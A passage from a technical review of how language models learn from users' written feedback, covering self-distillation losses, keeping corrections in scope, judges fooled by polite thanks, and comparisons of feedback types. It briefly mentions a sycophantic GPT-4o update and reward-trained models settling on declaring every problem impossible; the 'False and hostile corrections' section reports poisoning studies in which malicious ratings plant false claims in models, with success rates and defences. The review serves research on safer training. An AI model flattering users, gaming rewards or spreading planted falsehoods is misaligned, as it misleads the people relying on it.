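| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Text feedback more than doubled accuracy on Knights and Knaves, but on MATH500 it added only 2 to 4 points to the 15 that rewards alone had achieved. Song and colleagues note that the gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training problems, as in the puzzles and LitBench. Some models trained on rewards also got stuck in a bad habit, such as declaring every problem impossible, which a critique could correct.

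To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. The learner still had a second attempt and was told whether its first was correct, so those two things alone don't explain the gain.

But the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model with about 29 times as many parameters as the learner. Its explanations of errors could also pass on knowledge of logic or mathematics that the learner lacked. Replacing the critiques with "incorrect" removed both the explanations and that knowledge, so the test can't separate their effects. To separate them, the researchers would need critiques from a model no stronger than the learner.

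SDPO scored 7.6 points higher than GRPO on LiveCodeBench. This result is easier to interpret because the feedback came from running the code and from the model's own successful attempts. It suggests that text feedback can help even when it doesn't come from a stronger model.

### What to repeat in a correction

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares giving a model the correct answer with giving it a critique that follows its own solution step by step. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the correct solution wrote the critiques, copying the steps that were right and rewriting the ones that were wrong. The model being trained had 1.7 billion parameters.

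On 30 test problems, with 12 attempts at each, the learner averaged 35.8% after training on the critiques, 30.6% after training on the correct solutions and 19.7% after training on rewards. Critiques and solutions both did much better than rewards, but it is uncertain which of the two is better, because they differ by the equivalent of fewer than two problems and the researchers picked the best checkpoint for each method by its score on those same problems.

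When the self-teacher saw the standard solution, nearly every token in the model's attempt got a negative advantage, even if the attempt was entirely correct. The standard solution used different notation and wording, and self-distillation penalized those differences as if they were mistakes. When the self-teacher saw the step-by-step critiques instead, correct steps got positive advantages and the negative advantages clustered around the error.

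Copying the correct steps was essential. When the critique said only "This step is correct", advantages on the correct steps turned negative again, because the self-teacher's context no longer included the model's wording. Hübotter and colleagues found that showing the self-teacher the whole failed attempt did harm, but that attempt included the mistake, which Kara and Ersoy's critiques left out.

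A user who writes "It's 60 days, not 30; the rest is fine" uses the shorthand that failed in these experiments. The developer can expand it by replacing "30" with "60" in the original summary and showing the result to the self-teacher. A lawyer's fresh summary would be a worse choice, even if better written, because it would differ from the model's throughout. But the edited version also contains the six sentences and the flattery, and copying it would reinforce them. The developer should keep only the parts that someone has checked.

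### Where self-distillation can go wrong

Self-distillation assumes that moving towards a better self-teacher makes the model better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this isn't always true. In an example with invented numbers, a user comments, "Three sentences, please." With this comment in its input, the model almost stops writing long summaries but gets the date wrong about as often as before. The last two columns show the effect of one small, idealized training step with SDPO's loss and with the loss Agrawal and colleagues propose.

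| Summary | Reward | Without the comment | With the comment | After a step with SDPO's loss | After a step with the proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, three sentences | 1 | 10% | 60% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Right date, six sentences | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39.5% | 45.1% |
| Wrong date | 0 | 40% | 39% | 46.6% | 39.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 0.376 |

SDPO's loss depends on the log of the ratio between the model's and the self-teacher's probabilities, and this ratio is extreme for long summaries. The step therefore moves a lot of probability away from long summaries, mostly to summaries with the wrong date. The average reward falls, even though the self-teacher is much better than the model. In this example, repeating the step with the same target would eventually make the model match the self-teacher. In real training the target keeps changing, so a model may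 never recover the lost reward.

Agrawal and colleagues replace SDPO's loss with the forward cross-entropy,

−Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where v runs over all possible next tokens. A small step with this loss moves every probability the same fraction of the way to the self-teacher's. If the self-teacher is better on average, the model improves. The loss also works with sampled text when the self-teacher's probabilities aren't available, so a person's rewritten summary could take the self-teacher's place.

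Their Proposition 3 concerns credit assignment. SDPO adjusts each token's probability according to how much the self-teacher's probability for that token differs from the model's, taking the preceding text as given. Suppose the summary opens with "Here is a full overview", and the self-teacher gives lower probability than the model only at the start of the fourth sentence. SDPO makes a fourth sentence less likely but leaves the opening alone, even though the opening committed the model to a long summary.

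The proof uses a problem with two decisions, in which the disagreement appears only after one of the possible first choices. SDPO's update never changes that first choice, and the model settles at an average reward of 1/3. An update that takes later disagreement into account reaches 2/5. To get this effect, Agrawal and colleagues add the term

Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · (total disagreement after token t)

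to the gradient of the loss, so that training also discourages early tokens that lead to trouble later. The proof establishes that such problems exist, but not how often they arise when a model learns from feedback.

Their method, DistIL, makes both changes. On LiveCodeBench it solved 48.2% of problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. On science questions, after five hours of training, it averaged about 3 points higher than SDPO with each of two models. The gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show which of the changes produced them. SDPO still beat GRPO in these tests, so its theoretical flaws evidently don't prevent it from working.

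Shen and colleagues question what the token advantages measure. They show that, if the model's probabilities with and without the feedback are consistent with each other, the advantages in a response add up to

ln [P(f | x, y) / P(f | x)].

This measures how much more likely the response makes the feedback. Rewarding it would be a mistake when the feedback is a complaint, because a summary that wrongly says 30 days makes the complaint "It's 60 days, not 30" more likely. The self-teacher's prompt probably prevents this problem by presenting the comment as guidance for a new answer, so developers should word that prompt carefully.

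Shen and colleagues are concerned with a different weakness. A response can also earn credit for phrases that would fit the feedback whatever the question was, which is how the stock phrase in their programming example scored so well. Their remedy, called CREDIT, swaps the prompt for an unrelated one, x′, and checks whether the self-teacher still favors the token. The corrected advantage is

Aₜ − λ ln π(yₜ | x′, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

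The method gives less credit to a token that remains likely with the wrong prompt than to one that depends on the right prompt. With λ = 0.1, it raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 48.1% to 49.8%. On science and tool use, it raised the average from 66.0% to 67.0% for one model and from 63.8% to 68.2% for another. Larger values of λ removed useful credit too, and accuracy fell.

The scores on individual science and tool-use tests have margins of error of 5 to 12 points, so only the overall pattern favors CREDIT. The feedback in these experiments was test results and correct answers, not user comments.

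If the developer applies CREDIT to the contract correction by swapping in another contract and keeping the comment "It's 60 days, not 30", the self-teacher will still favor "60" because the number is in the comment. CREDIT could therefore take some credit away from "60", even though the user supplied it. That may be desirable, since a model that learned to write "60" without reading the contract would get the next contract wrong.

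## Keeping a correction within its intended scope

A model that learned to write "60 days" in every contract summary would apply a correct comment far too widely. Most comments carry this risk because users point out a flaw but seldom say where the fix applies. If the user had written only "Too long", a developer could interpret the comment in four ways.

| Where the remedy applies | What the developer would do | What happens if this reading is wrong |
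|---|---|---|
| This response | Shorten the summary and store nothing | The user gets another long summary next time and has to complain again |
| This user | Store a note that the user likes short answers | The user asks for a detailed account of one clause and gets two lines, or other users keep getting summaries that are too long |
| All summaries | Train the model to write shorter summaries | Someone who wants a full overview gets three sentences that leave out the termination fee |
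| Everything the model writes | Train the model to be brief | Explanations of mathematics lose steps that readers need |

If the developer reads a comment about length too narrowly, users will complain again and the developer can fix the mistake. Reading it too broadly makes responses worse for people who never complained about length, and they may not know why.

The user had asked for a three-sentence summary of the contract, so the general lesson is to keep to a length limit when the user sets one. None of the four readings quite matches this lesson, which the developer can learn only from the prompt.

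### Learning a rule without changing everything else

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback that sets a rule for certain situations, such as answering specific Python questions with code and no explanation. They put each rule in a model's prompt and told the model to apply it only where it was relevant. The model often applied the rules elsewhere too, which they call overgeneralization.

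Their remedy, C3PO, turns one rule into a training set. For the rule "Keep contract summaries to three sentences", it would work like this:

1. GPT-4 writes prompts within the rule's scope, such as "Summarize this lease."
2. GPT-4 also writes prompts that look similar but fall outside the scope, such as "Explain this lease's termination clause in detail."
3. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset.
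4. The model answers all the prompts, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow the rule.

Training minimises

L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_imitation(unrelated) + λ₂ L_imitation(similar).

The first term is the DPO loss, with the revised answer as the preferred answer in each pair. The other two train the model to imitate its own original answers, which discourages changes where the rule doesn't apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two terms.

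The researchers tested 100 rules on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the table, the second column shows how much better the model followed a rule than before, on a scale from −1 to 1. The third shows how much its behavior changed on prompts where the rule didn't apply, so 0 is ideal. The last column is the average of the second column and 1 minus the third.

| Method | Improvement in scope | Change out of scope | Overall |
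|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitating revised answers and unchanged out-of-scope answers | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

C3PO followed the rules somewhat less well than prompting did, but it changed out-of-scope behavior less than a third as much. A stricter constraint, which required the model to match its original token probabilities on out-of-scope prompts, made it follow the rules less well.

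GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts and scored 86 of the 100 rules. A current model would probably be better at deciding when a rule in its prompt applies. A bigger limitation for user feedback is that the researchers chose rules with a limited scope, often stated in the rule itself. If the feedback were just "Too long", GPT-4 would have to guess the scope before writing any prompts, and the model would then be trained to follow that guess.

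### Sorting the parts of a comment

SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, uses the original request to work out a correction's scope. The model splits a comment into separate points and checks, for each one, whether a fully valid response to the request would have to satisfy it. Let V(x) be the set of fully valid responses to prompt x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies point c.

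- The point is a Fix if V(x; c) = V(x), so that every valid response satisfies it.
- It is a Spec if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, so that a valid response may satisfy it but doesn't have to.
- It is a Null if it gives no reliable direction for improving the response, for instance because it is vague, conflicts with the request or asks for something new.

Suppose the user writes, "It's 60 days, not 30, and I asked for three sentences. Put the dates first. The rest is fine." The corrections to the number of days and the response length are Fixes, and the request to put the dates first is a Spec. "The rest is fine" is a Null because it doesn't ask for a change, so SLIFT would not treat it as a reason to reinforce the flattery.

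SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a frozen model. The first, called the Generalist, learns the Fixes through self-distillation. At each token it minimises

KL(π_G ‖ π₀ with the Fixes) + 0.5 · KL(π_G ‖ π₀ without them),

where π_G is the Generalist and π₀ the original model. The second term limits changes unrelated to the Fixes. The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's response, then either leaves the response alone or gives instructions for one revision. Neither adapter learns anything from the Nulls.

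Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in a collection of real users' feedback as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. By this standard, only about a fifth of the points should change the model's default behavior.

Training with SLIFT on 15,000 examples of this feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval (precise instructions) and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests). The model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. SDPO, which learns from the entire comment, lowered the IFEval score to 79.8 and the AlpacaEval score to 41.8. But SDPO had slightly improved the same model on both benchmarks in its developers' own tests, which used other data and settings, so this comparison may exaggerate SLIFT's advantage.

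Versions of SLIFT with parts removed provide some of the clearest evidence about scope. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 65.9 on IFEval before any training and 69.7 with full SLIFT, but only 57.6 when the Specialist was trained without examples of leaving a response alone. That Specialist was probably adding refinements that broke the user's instructions.

They also tried teaching the Specs to the Generalist as default behavior. Qwen3-8B then scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 47.0 when they ignored the Specs. Ministral scored slightly higher with the Specs as defaults (64.6) than when they were ignored (64.3), so the harm from applying a preference too widely seems to depend on the model.

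SLIFT sorts real feedback less reliably than simulated feedback. A separate LLM judge agreed with the assigned category for 84% of sampled points from real users and 91% from simulated users. Of 500 points from real users that SLIFT classed as Fixes, the judge labeled 44 as optional, and training on those would turn optional refinements into defaults.

SLIFT also has no category for corrections meant for only one user. The Specialist is trained on everyone's Specs and has no information about who is asking, so one person's "Put the dates first" could change the order of other people's summaries. SLIFT reduces this risk by building the Specialist's training examples only from refinements that the request or response gives some reason to apply. "Stop flattering me" would probably be a Spec too, since a summary that ends with a compliment can still be valid, even if nearly all users would prefer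 it without one.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

A model shouldn't learn from some user reactions, and a few of them can do a lot of damage. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations in which small models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) learned from their own work for up to a simulated year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and simulated users reacted in words. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those each night.

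Most of the simulations used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model initially scored about 13 out of 100. Models trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 on day 14. In a year-long test, self-judging models that were also given the users' words peaked at about 52 and ended the year at 5.

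Kongsilp also trained separate judges that saw only the request and the user's reaction. One of them treated politeness as approval, giving the top score when a model failed to buy anything but the user thanked it warmly for trying. Three of five models learned from such attempts on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

A revised judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It classified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of the five models trained with the revised judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, nearly all of them real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why their scores fell.

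In customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, the simulated customer couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes in the database. The revised judge correctly read the customers' thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training with this judge, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on real successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, possibly because about three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks.

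Across 97 two-week WebShop simulations, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison. Of the 20 models with a judge that read reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher.

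The users were simulated, the models were tiny, and the models learned little in WebShop beyond completing a purchase. The revised judge's labelling guide also contained an example almost identical to a reaction the earlier judge had got wrong. These judges mainly sorted reactions into approval and disapproval, so the experiments test which feedback to trust, not what a model can learn from a detailed correction. Still, a user who hasn't opened the contract is in the same position as the customer who can't see the database.

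### False and hostile corrections

A user may mistakenly base a correction on last year's contract when the current one is in the prompt. SLIFT may catch the mistake, because its instructions class anything that conflicts with the request as a Null. If it doesn't, training rewards the model for contradicting the contract in its prompt, and the model might do the same with other people's contracts.

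Some users submit false feedback on purpose. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make a model speak well or badly of a chosen target by adding false preference comparisons that make up only 1–5% of the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary user's ratings can also plant false claims that then reach all of the model's users.

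In one test, malicious ratings made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples. The trained model chose a false claim about an invented subject in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before training. Even with 100 honest examples for each malicious one, a model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%.

False claims were much harder to plant when the model answered in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claims. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and commercial products may have defenses that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

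Free text could make such attacks easier, because the attacker can write the false claim directly. A developer can check feedback in three main ways, before or after training on it.

Comparing users with each other can help filter out unreliable labels. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognize unsafe messages when half the users deliberately gave wrong labels 80% of the time. Its error rate was 31% without filtering, 19% after they removed individual labels that looked wrong, and 12% when they also considered each user's whole record. *BlenderBot 3* reports that methods of this kind also worked best on data from its public chatbot. But in Ju, Xu and colleagues' tests, the same filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when the hostile users submitted only unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

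*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) proposes having several users grade the same item. The method could infer the right labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent, because a person who always lies is informative once you know that they lie. It was less accurate when the trolls answered at random.

Agreement among users is less useful for the contract, because perhaps only one user has uploaded it. Users can also share a misconception, such as that notice periods are always 30 days. The developer therefore needs to check factual corrections against a source, in this case by having a person or a second model read the termination clause. This works for dates and figures but can't show whether a summary should put the dates first.

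Finally, the developer can test the trained model on examples it hasn't seen. The test has to cover the subject of the correction. A general benchmark isn't enough, because Hillel and colleagues' models scored about the same on one before and after the attack. For the notice period, the test could use equal numbers of contracts with periods of 30, 60 and 90 days, so that a model that always writes "60" gets two-thirds of them wrong. C3PO's three groups of prompts are a good template for testing changes in length or style.

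### Storing a correction or training on it

A product can store a correction as a note and add it to that user's later prompts. The note takes effect immediately, the user can delete it, and a mistake in it affects only that user. Training on the correction changes the model for everyone and doesn't take up space in the prompt, but it is slower and much harder to undo.

Notes also lengthen every request as they accumulate. Fifty notes of 20 tokens each add 1,000 tokens, unless the product retrieves only the relevant ones. Either way, the model or the retrieval system has to decide which notes apply, and the prompting results of Stephan and colleagues show that a model can get this wrong.

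*Different Feedback, Different Updates* compares memory systems with training methods on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without any feedback. Four memory systems lowered its score to between 43.0 and 47.5. Of the training methods, only SLIFT improved the score much, to 55.9. Imitating revised answers gave 48.6, DPO 47.8 and SDPO 49.6. But the benchmark measures whether feedback on some requests improves responses to others. It doesn't test whether a saved note helps when the same user returns with the same preference, which is where memory should work best.

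A sensible rule is to make the narrowest change that covers the problem:

- If the comment concerns only this response, revise the response and store nothing.
- If the remedy depends on who is asking, store it for that user.
- If the request itself called for it, so that anyone making the same request would need it, check that the correction is true and then train on it.

Preferences that many users share need one more calculation. Suppose a share s of users would gain an amount g from a new default and the others would lose an amount l. The change helps on average if

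s · g > (1 − s) · l, or s > l / (g + l).

If a change hurts each user who doesn't want it twice as much as it helps each user who does, more than two-thirds of users must want it for the total gain to exceed the total loss. The developer should estimate that share from a random sample of users, not from complaints.

When the scope is unclear, starting with a note is safer, because a developer can add it to the training data later but can't easily remove a lesson from the model's weights. Changing the model's standing instructions is a middle option, since it affects every user but is quick to reverse. OpenAI did this as a first response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

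Under this rule, the model uses the correction "60 days" only for follow-up questions about that contract, while training on many contracts teaches it to check the termination clause. The three-sentence limit also goes into training, because the user had asked for it. "Put the dates first" becomes a note for one user. "Stop flattering me" also becomes a note for one user, until a survey shows whether enough other users want the same.

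## Testing whether the text added anything

Checking comments and working out where each one applies takes far more effort than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained on comments may improve, but that doesn't show that the words helped. Training on ratings of the same responses, or extra training on almost anything, might have improved it as much. For example, when Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend trained a model on randomly chosen responses, it did nearly as well as one trained on praised responses.

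A fair test trains two copies of the same model on the same responses with the same method, varying only the information in the feedback. For the contract summary, one copy would learn from "The user was dissatisfied" and the other from "It's 60 days, not 30." If the second copy also had a better training algorithm, any advantage it showed could come from the algorithm rather than the correction.

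The wording of feedback can also affect the result. The experiments in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a paper on refining machine translations, separate wording from content by changing a comment's tone or format while aiming to keep its score, main issue and main recommendation the same. They vary the amount of supporting detail separately.

Few studies meet this standard. The RLTF experiments came close by replacing critiques with bare verdicts, but a much stronger model had written the critiques.

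### What FITS compared

The FITS experiments of 2022 were an early comparison of several kinds of feedback on the same responses. Xu, Ung and colleagues had crowdworkers choose a task, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau, and ask a chatbot for help. The workers rated each response as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For each unsatisfactory response, they wrote what was wrong and picked a cause from the menu used in the earlier calculation of 1.57 bits.

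The menu choice determined which correction workers gave next. Those who blamed the search query wrote a better one, those who blamed how the chatbot used the results selected the relevant passage, and the rest wrote a better response. The chatbot then used the correction to continue the conversation.

The researchers used the feedback to train two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Workers then talked to the trained versions and judged each response. The table shows the share of responses they called good.

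| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary ratings, used to rerank candidates | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary ratings, through DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better responses written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Feedback on the failing module | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Module feedback and ratings, through DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

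Comments did slightly worse than ratings through DIRECTOR for BlenderBot 2 and clearly worse for SeeKeR. SeeKeR's gain from comments was the only gain in the table that was not statistically significant.

The better responses that people wrote were also free text, and they count as corrections because they show what the chatbot should have said. Training on them worked better than training on ratings for BlenderBot 2 but worse for SeeKeR. Module feedback also contained more than a menu choice, since it included better search queries and the relevant passages.

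Module feedback had its clearest effect on search queries. Bad queries led to errors in 12.1% of BlenderBot 2's responses before training, 11.4% after training on ratings through DIRECTOR, and 8.4% after training on module feedback. Module feedback can help more here because a better query can train the part of the system that writes queries, while a thumbs-down doesn't show that the query was at fault. But BlenderBot 2's failures to use the search results well rose from 18.6% to 20.8% with module feedback.

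### How DIRECTOR uses ratings

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model two output layers, called heads. The language head computes the usual probability of each possible next token. The classifier head estimates, for each of those tokens, the probability that the text including it is desirable. The model then chooses its next token from the combined probabilities

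P(xₜ) = (1/Z) · P_language(xₜ) · P_desirable(xₜ)^γ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and γ sets the classifier's influence. With γ = 0, the model behaves like an ordinary language model. With γ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for the next token, given that the text should be desirable.

Suppose the contract summary so far ends with "The notice period is", and the classifier has learned to check the contract. The numbers are invented, and γ is 1.

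| Next token | Language head | Classifier head | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 29% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Anything else | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |

The two heads share the rest of the network and train together by minimising

L_language + γ · L_classifier.

The first loss is the usual one for predicting text. The second is the negative log of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A response with a thumbs-up can train both heads, but one with a thumbs-down trains only the classifier.

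DIRECTOR doesn't solve credit assignment. A thumbs-down labels every token in the response as undesirable, so the classifier needs many responses to learn which tokens mattered. But DIRECTOR can steer a response while the model is writing it, whereas reranking works only if at least one finished candidate is good. DIRECTOR is also fast, because the classifier head scores all possible next tokens at once. In an earlier test with toxic prompts, people judged 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 responses safe, compared with 54 from the unmodified model.

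### Why comments lagged behind

Xu, Ung and colleagues used a much less direct method for comments. They had the model predict the comments, a technique from Hancock and colleagues that improves replies only as a side effect.

FITS therefore compared combinations of feedback and algorithm. Switching from reranking to DIRECTOR while still using ratings raised the share of good responses by 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2 and 1.8 for SeeKeR. For BlenderBot 2, comments worked better than ratings with one algorithm and worse with the other. The researchers thought comments were a less clear signal than examples of better responses, but expected that other algorithms might use them better.

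In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset and BlenderBot 2 to test JUICER, which rewrites bad replies. They kept all the comments but only a fifth of the ratings and a fifth of the better responses supplied by workers. The retrained chatbot gave good responses 41.9% of the time, or 45.5% with DIRECTOR. The figure was 37.0% when Xu, Ung and colleagues had trained it to predict comments.

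The comparison is confounded because JUICER also learned from 1,376 better responses written by workers and from replies that a classifier had labelled as good. Training only on the workers' better responses in that fifth of the data had already reached 39.4%. JUICER without DIRECTOR produced more good responses than the original chatbot, but workers' average rating of whole conversations hardly changed (3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.09).

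A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair test. The researchers trained the rewriting model on the same bad replies with and without the comment in its input. They then compared its replacements with what workers had written, using F1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 100. On topics the model hadn't seen in training, the comment raised the score from 19.0 to 21.8, so it helped the model write something closer to what the user wanted.

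That doesn't show how much the comments helped the final chatbot. Leaving the rewritten replies out of its training lowered its own F1 score on new topics only from 18.5 to 17.9. The researchers also filtered out comments such as "You are talking nonsense!", which identify a bad reply but don't help much in fixing it.

### New answers with and without the comment

Liu and colleagues tested newer models on real conversations. They took 1,000 prompts from each of two collections, LMSYS and WildChat, where the user's next message seemed to express dissatisfaction. GPT-4o-mini answered each prompt twice, once from the prompt alone and once with the original response and the user's comment added. A reward model then scored both answers. The table shows how often the answer written with the comment scored higher.

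| What the scorer saw | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the user's comment | 48% | 44% |
| Only the prompt | 19% | 9% |

The answers written with the comment did much better when the scorer was also given the comment, so GPT-4o-mini was evidently responding to what the users wrote. Even then, fresh answers won slightly more often.

The two answers differ in more than whether GPT-4o-mini had the comment. For the commented version, its input also included the original response, usually written by an older model. It may have kept that response's structure, or mistakes the comment didn't mention, whereas it wrote the fresh answer without the original response. A fairer comparison would include the original response both times and the comment only once.

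Liu and colleagues next trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the models' responses on MTBench, which has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests.

| Model and source of conversations | MTBench, fresh answers | MTBench, answers using comments | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, answers using comments |
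|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The comments helped in three of the four MTBench comparisons and hurt in all four WildBench comparisons. Vicuna's WildBench score was 26.0 before this training and fell when it learned from answers that used comments.

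The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. For example, if many users had asked for shorter contract summaries, the trained model might shorten the next one even when the user had asked for every clause.

### Planted errors and four levels of feedback

It is hard to know whether a real comment is correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by planting four kinds of error: a swapped cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a wrong name or number, and a reversed logical condition. They planted each kind in the responses to 500 prompts, producing 2,000 altered responses. People checked 64 of these and confirmed that the change had made the response wrong in 92% of cases.

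A large model (Gemini-3-Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty responses. Both always received the faulty response as input, whereas Liu and colleagues had generated fresh answers without it. An LLM judge, given the correct fix, assessed whether each revision had repaired the error.

| Feedback the model saw | Large model repaired | Small model repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
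| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that a problem exists, which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, produced roughly a third of the gain from the full correction for both models (3.4 of 9.3 points and 10.3 of 31.6). Naming the problem produced 70% of the gain for the large model and just over half for the small one. The small model was apparently worse at finding the fix even when told what was wrong.

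The large model gained fewer points because it had less room to improve. The full correction cut its failure rate by 68%, from 13.7% to 4.4%, and the small model's by 62%, from 50.8% to 19.2%. A correction was therefore about equally likely to fix a failed revision by either model.

The differences between levels are less precise than they appear in the table. The two middle rows each come from only 400 responses per model, and the large model's gain of 3.4 points is about as large as the margin of error. An appendix gives different averages for the large model, though in the same order (81.7% with no feedback, 84.9% when told that a problem exists and 90.9% when told what it is). There, the share of swapped causes and effects that the model repaired fell from 84.8% to 79.6% when it was told only that a problem existed. This may be chance, or the model may have changed something that was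 right.

Real comments also helped both models, as the resolution rates given at the start showed.

### A judge that misses the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, compare each revision made with feedback to the one made without it. The judge saw the conversation up to the user's request and the two revisions, but not the feedback. On real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision made without feedback 55% of the time and the one made with feedback 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. For the small model, the figures were 52% and 35%.

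A revision made without feedback can be the better one if it fixes the error and also improves something else. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and the one made without it had not.

| Cases where only the revision with feedback resolved the issue | Number of cases | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
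| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real comments, large model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real comments, small model | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge could detect these errors when the responses were otherwise identical. It preferred the original response to the damaged version at least 96.6% of the time. It did worse when comparing two revisions that also differed in structure, wording and detail. Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, which seem to have made the errors harder for the judge to detect.

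Judges also did worse on errors that models had trouble repairing. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the small model's revisions of planted errors, it picked the repaired one 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. A model that overlooks an error while revising may also overlook it while judging. Comments are most useful for these errors, so an evaluation that relies on such a judge will tend to underestimate how much comments help.

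The bias is stronger for some models than for others. In a smaller test of planted errors, the judge picked the repaired revision 95.2% of the time when GPT-OSS-20B had written both revisions.

### Noisy comments or blind judges

Liu and colleagues conclude that users' comments are noisy as training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that comments looked unhelpful because the automatic judges failed to recognize the repairs. Both groups found that automatic scoring favored answers written without the comment, so that result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

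The planted errors are the best evidence for the second explanation. The researchers knew what was wrong with each response, and the judge often missed repairs that another check had confirmed. People agreed well with that check on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

Agreement on real comments was only 0.24, in a sample of 63. Some revisions that supposedly resolved the issue may not have done so, and the judge could have been right to reject those. The 34% and 54% are therefore much weaker evidence of bias than the large model's 54.6% on planted errors.

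The test with planted errors reveals little about how noisy real comments are. Gemini-3-Flash planted the errors, wrote the simulated feedback and served as the large model that repaired the errors. It had access to each error when it wrote the feedback, so the full corrections were nearly always accurate. Real users make mistakes and have no record of the exact change that made a response wrong.

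Even an accurate comment may not help anyone else. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A judge who sees only the first request has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe.

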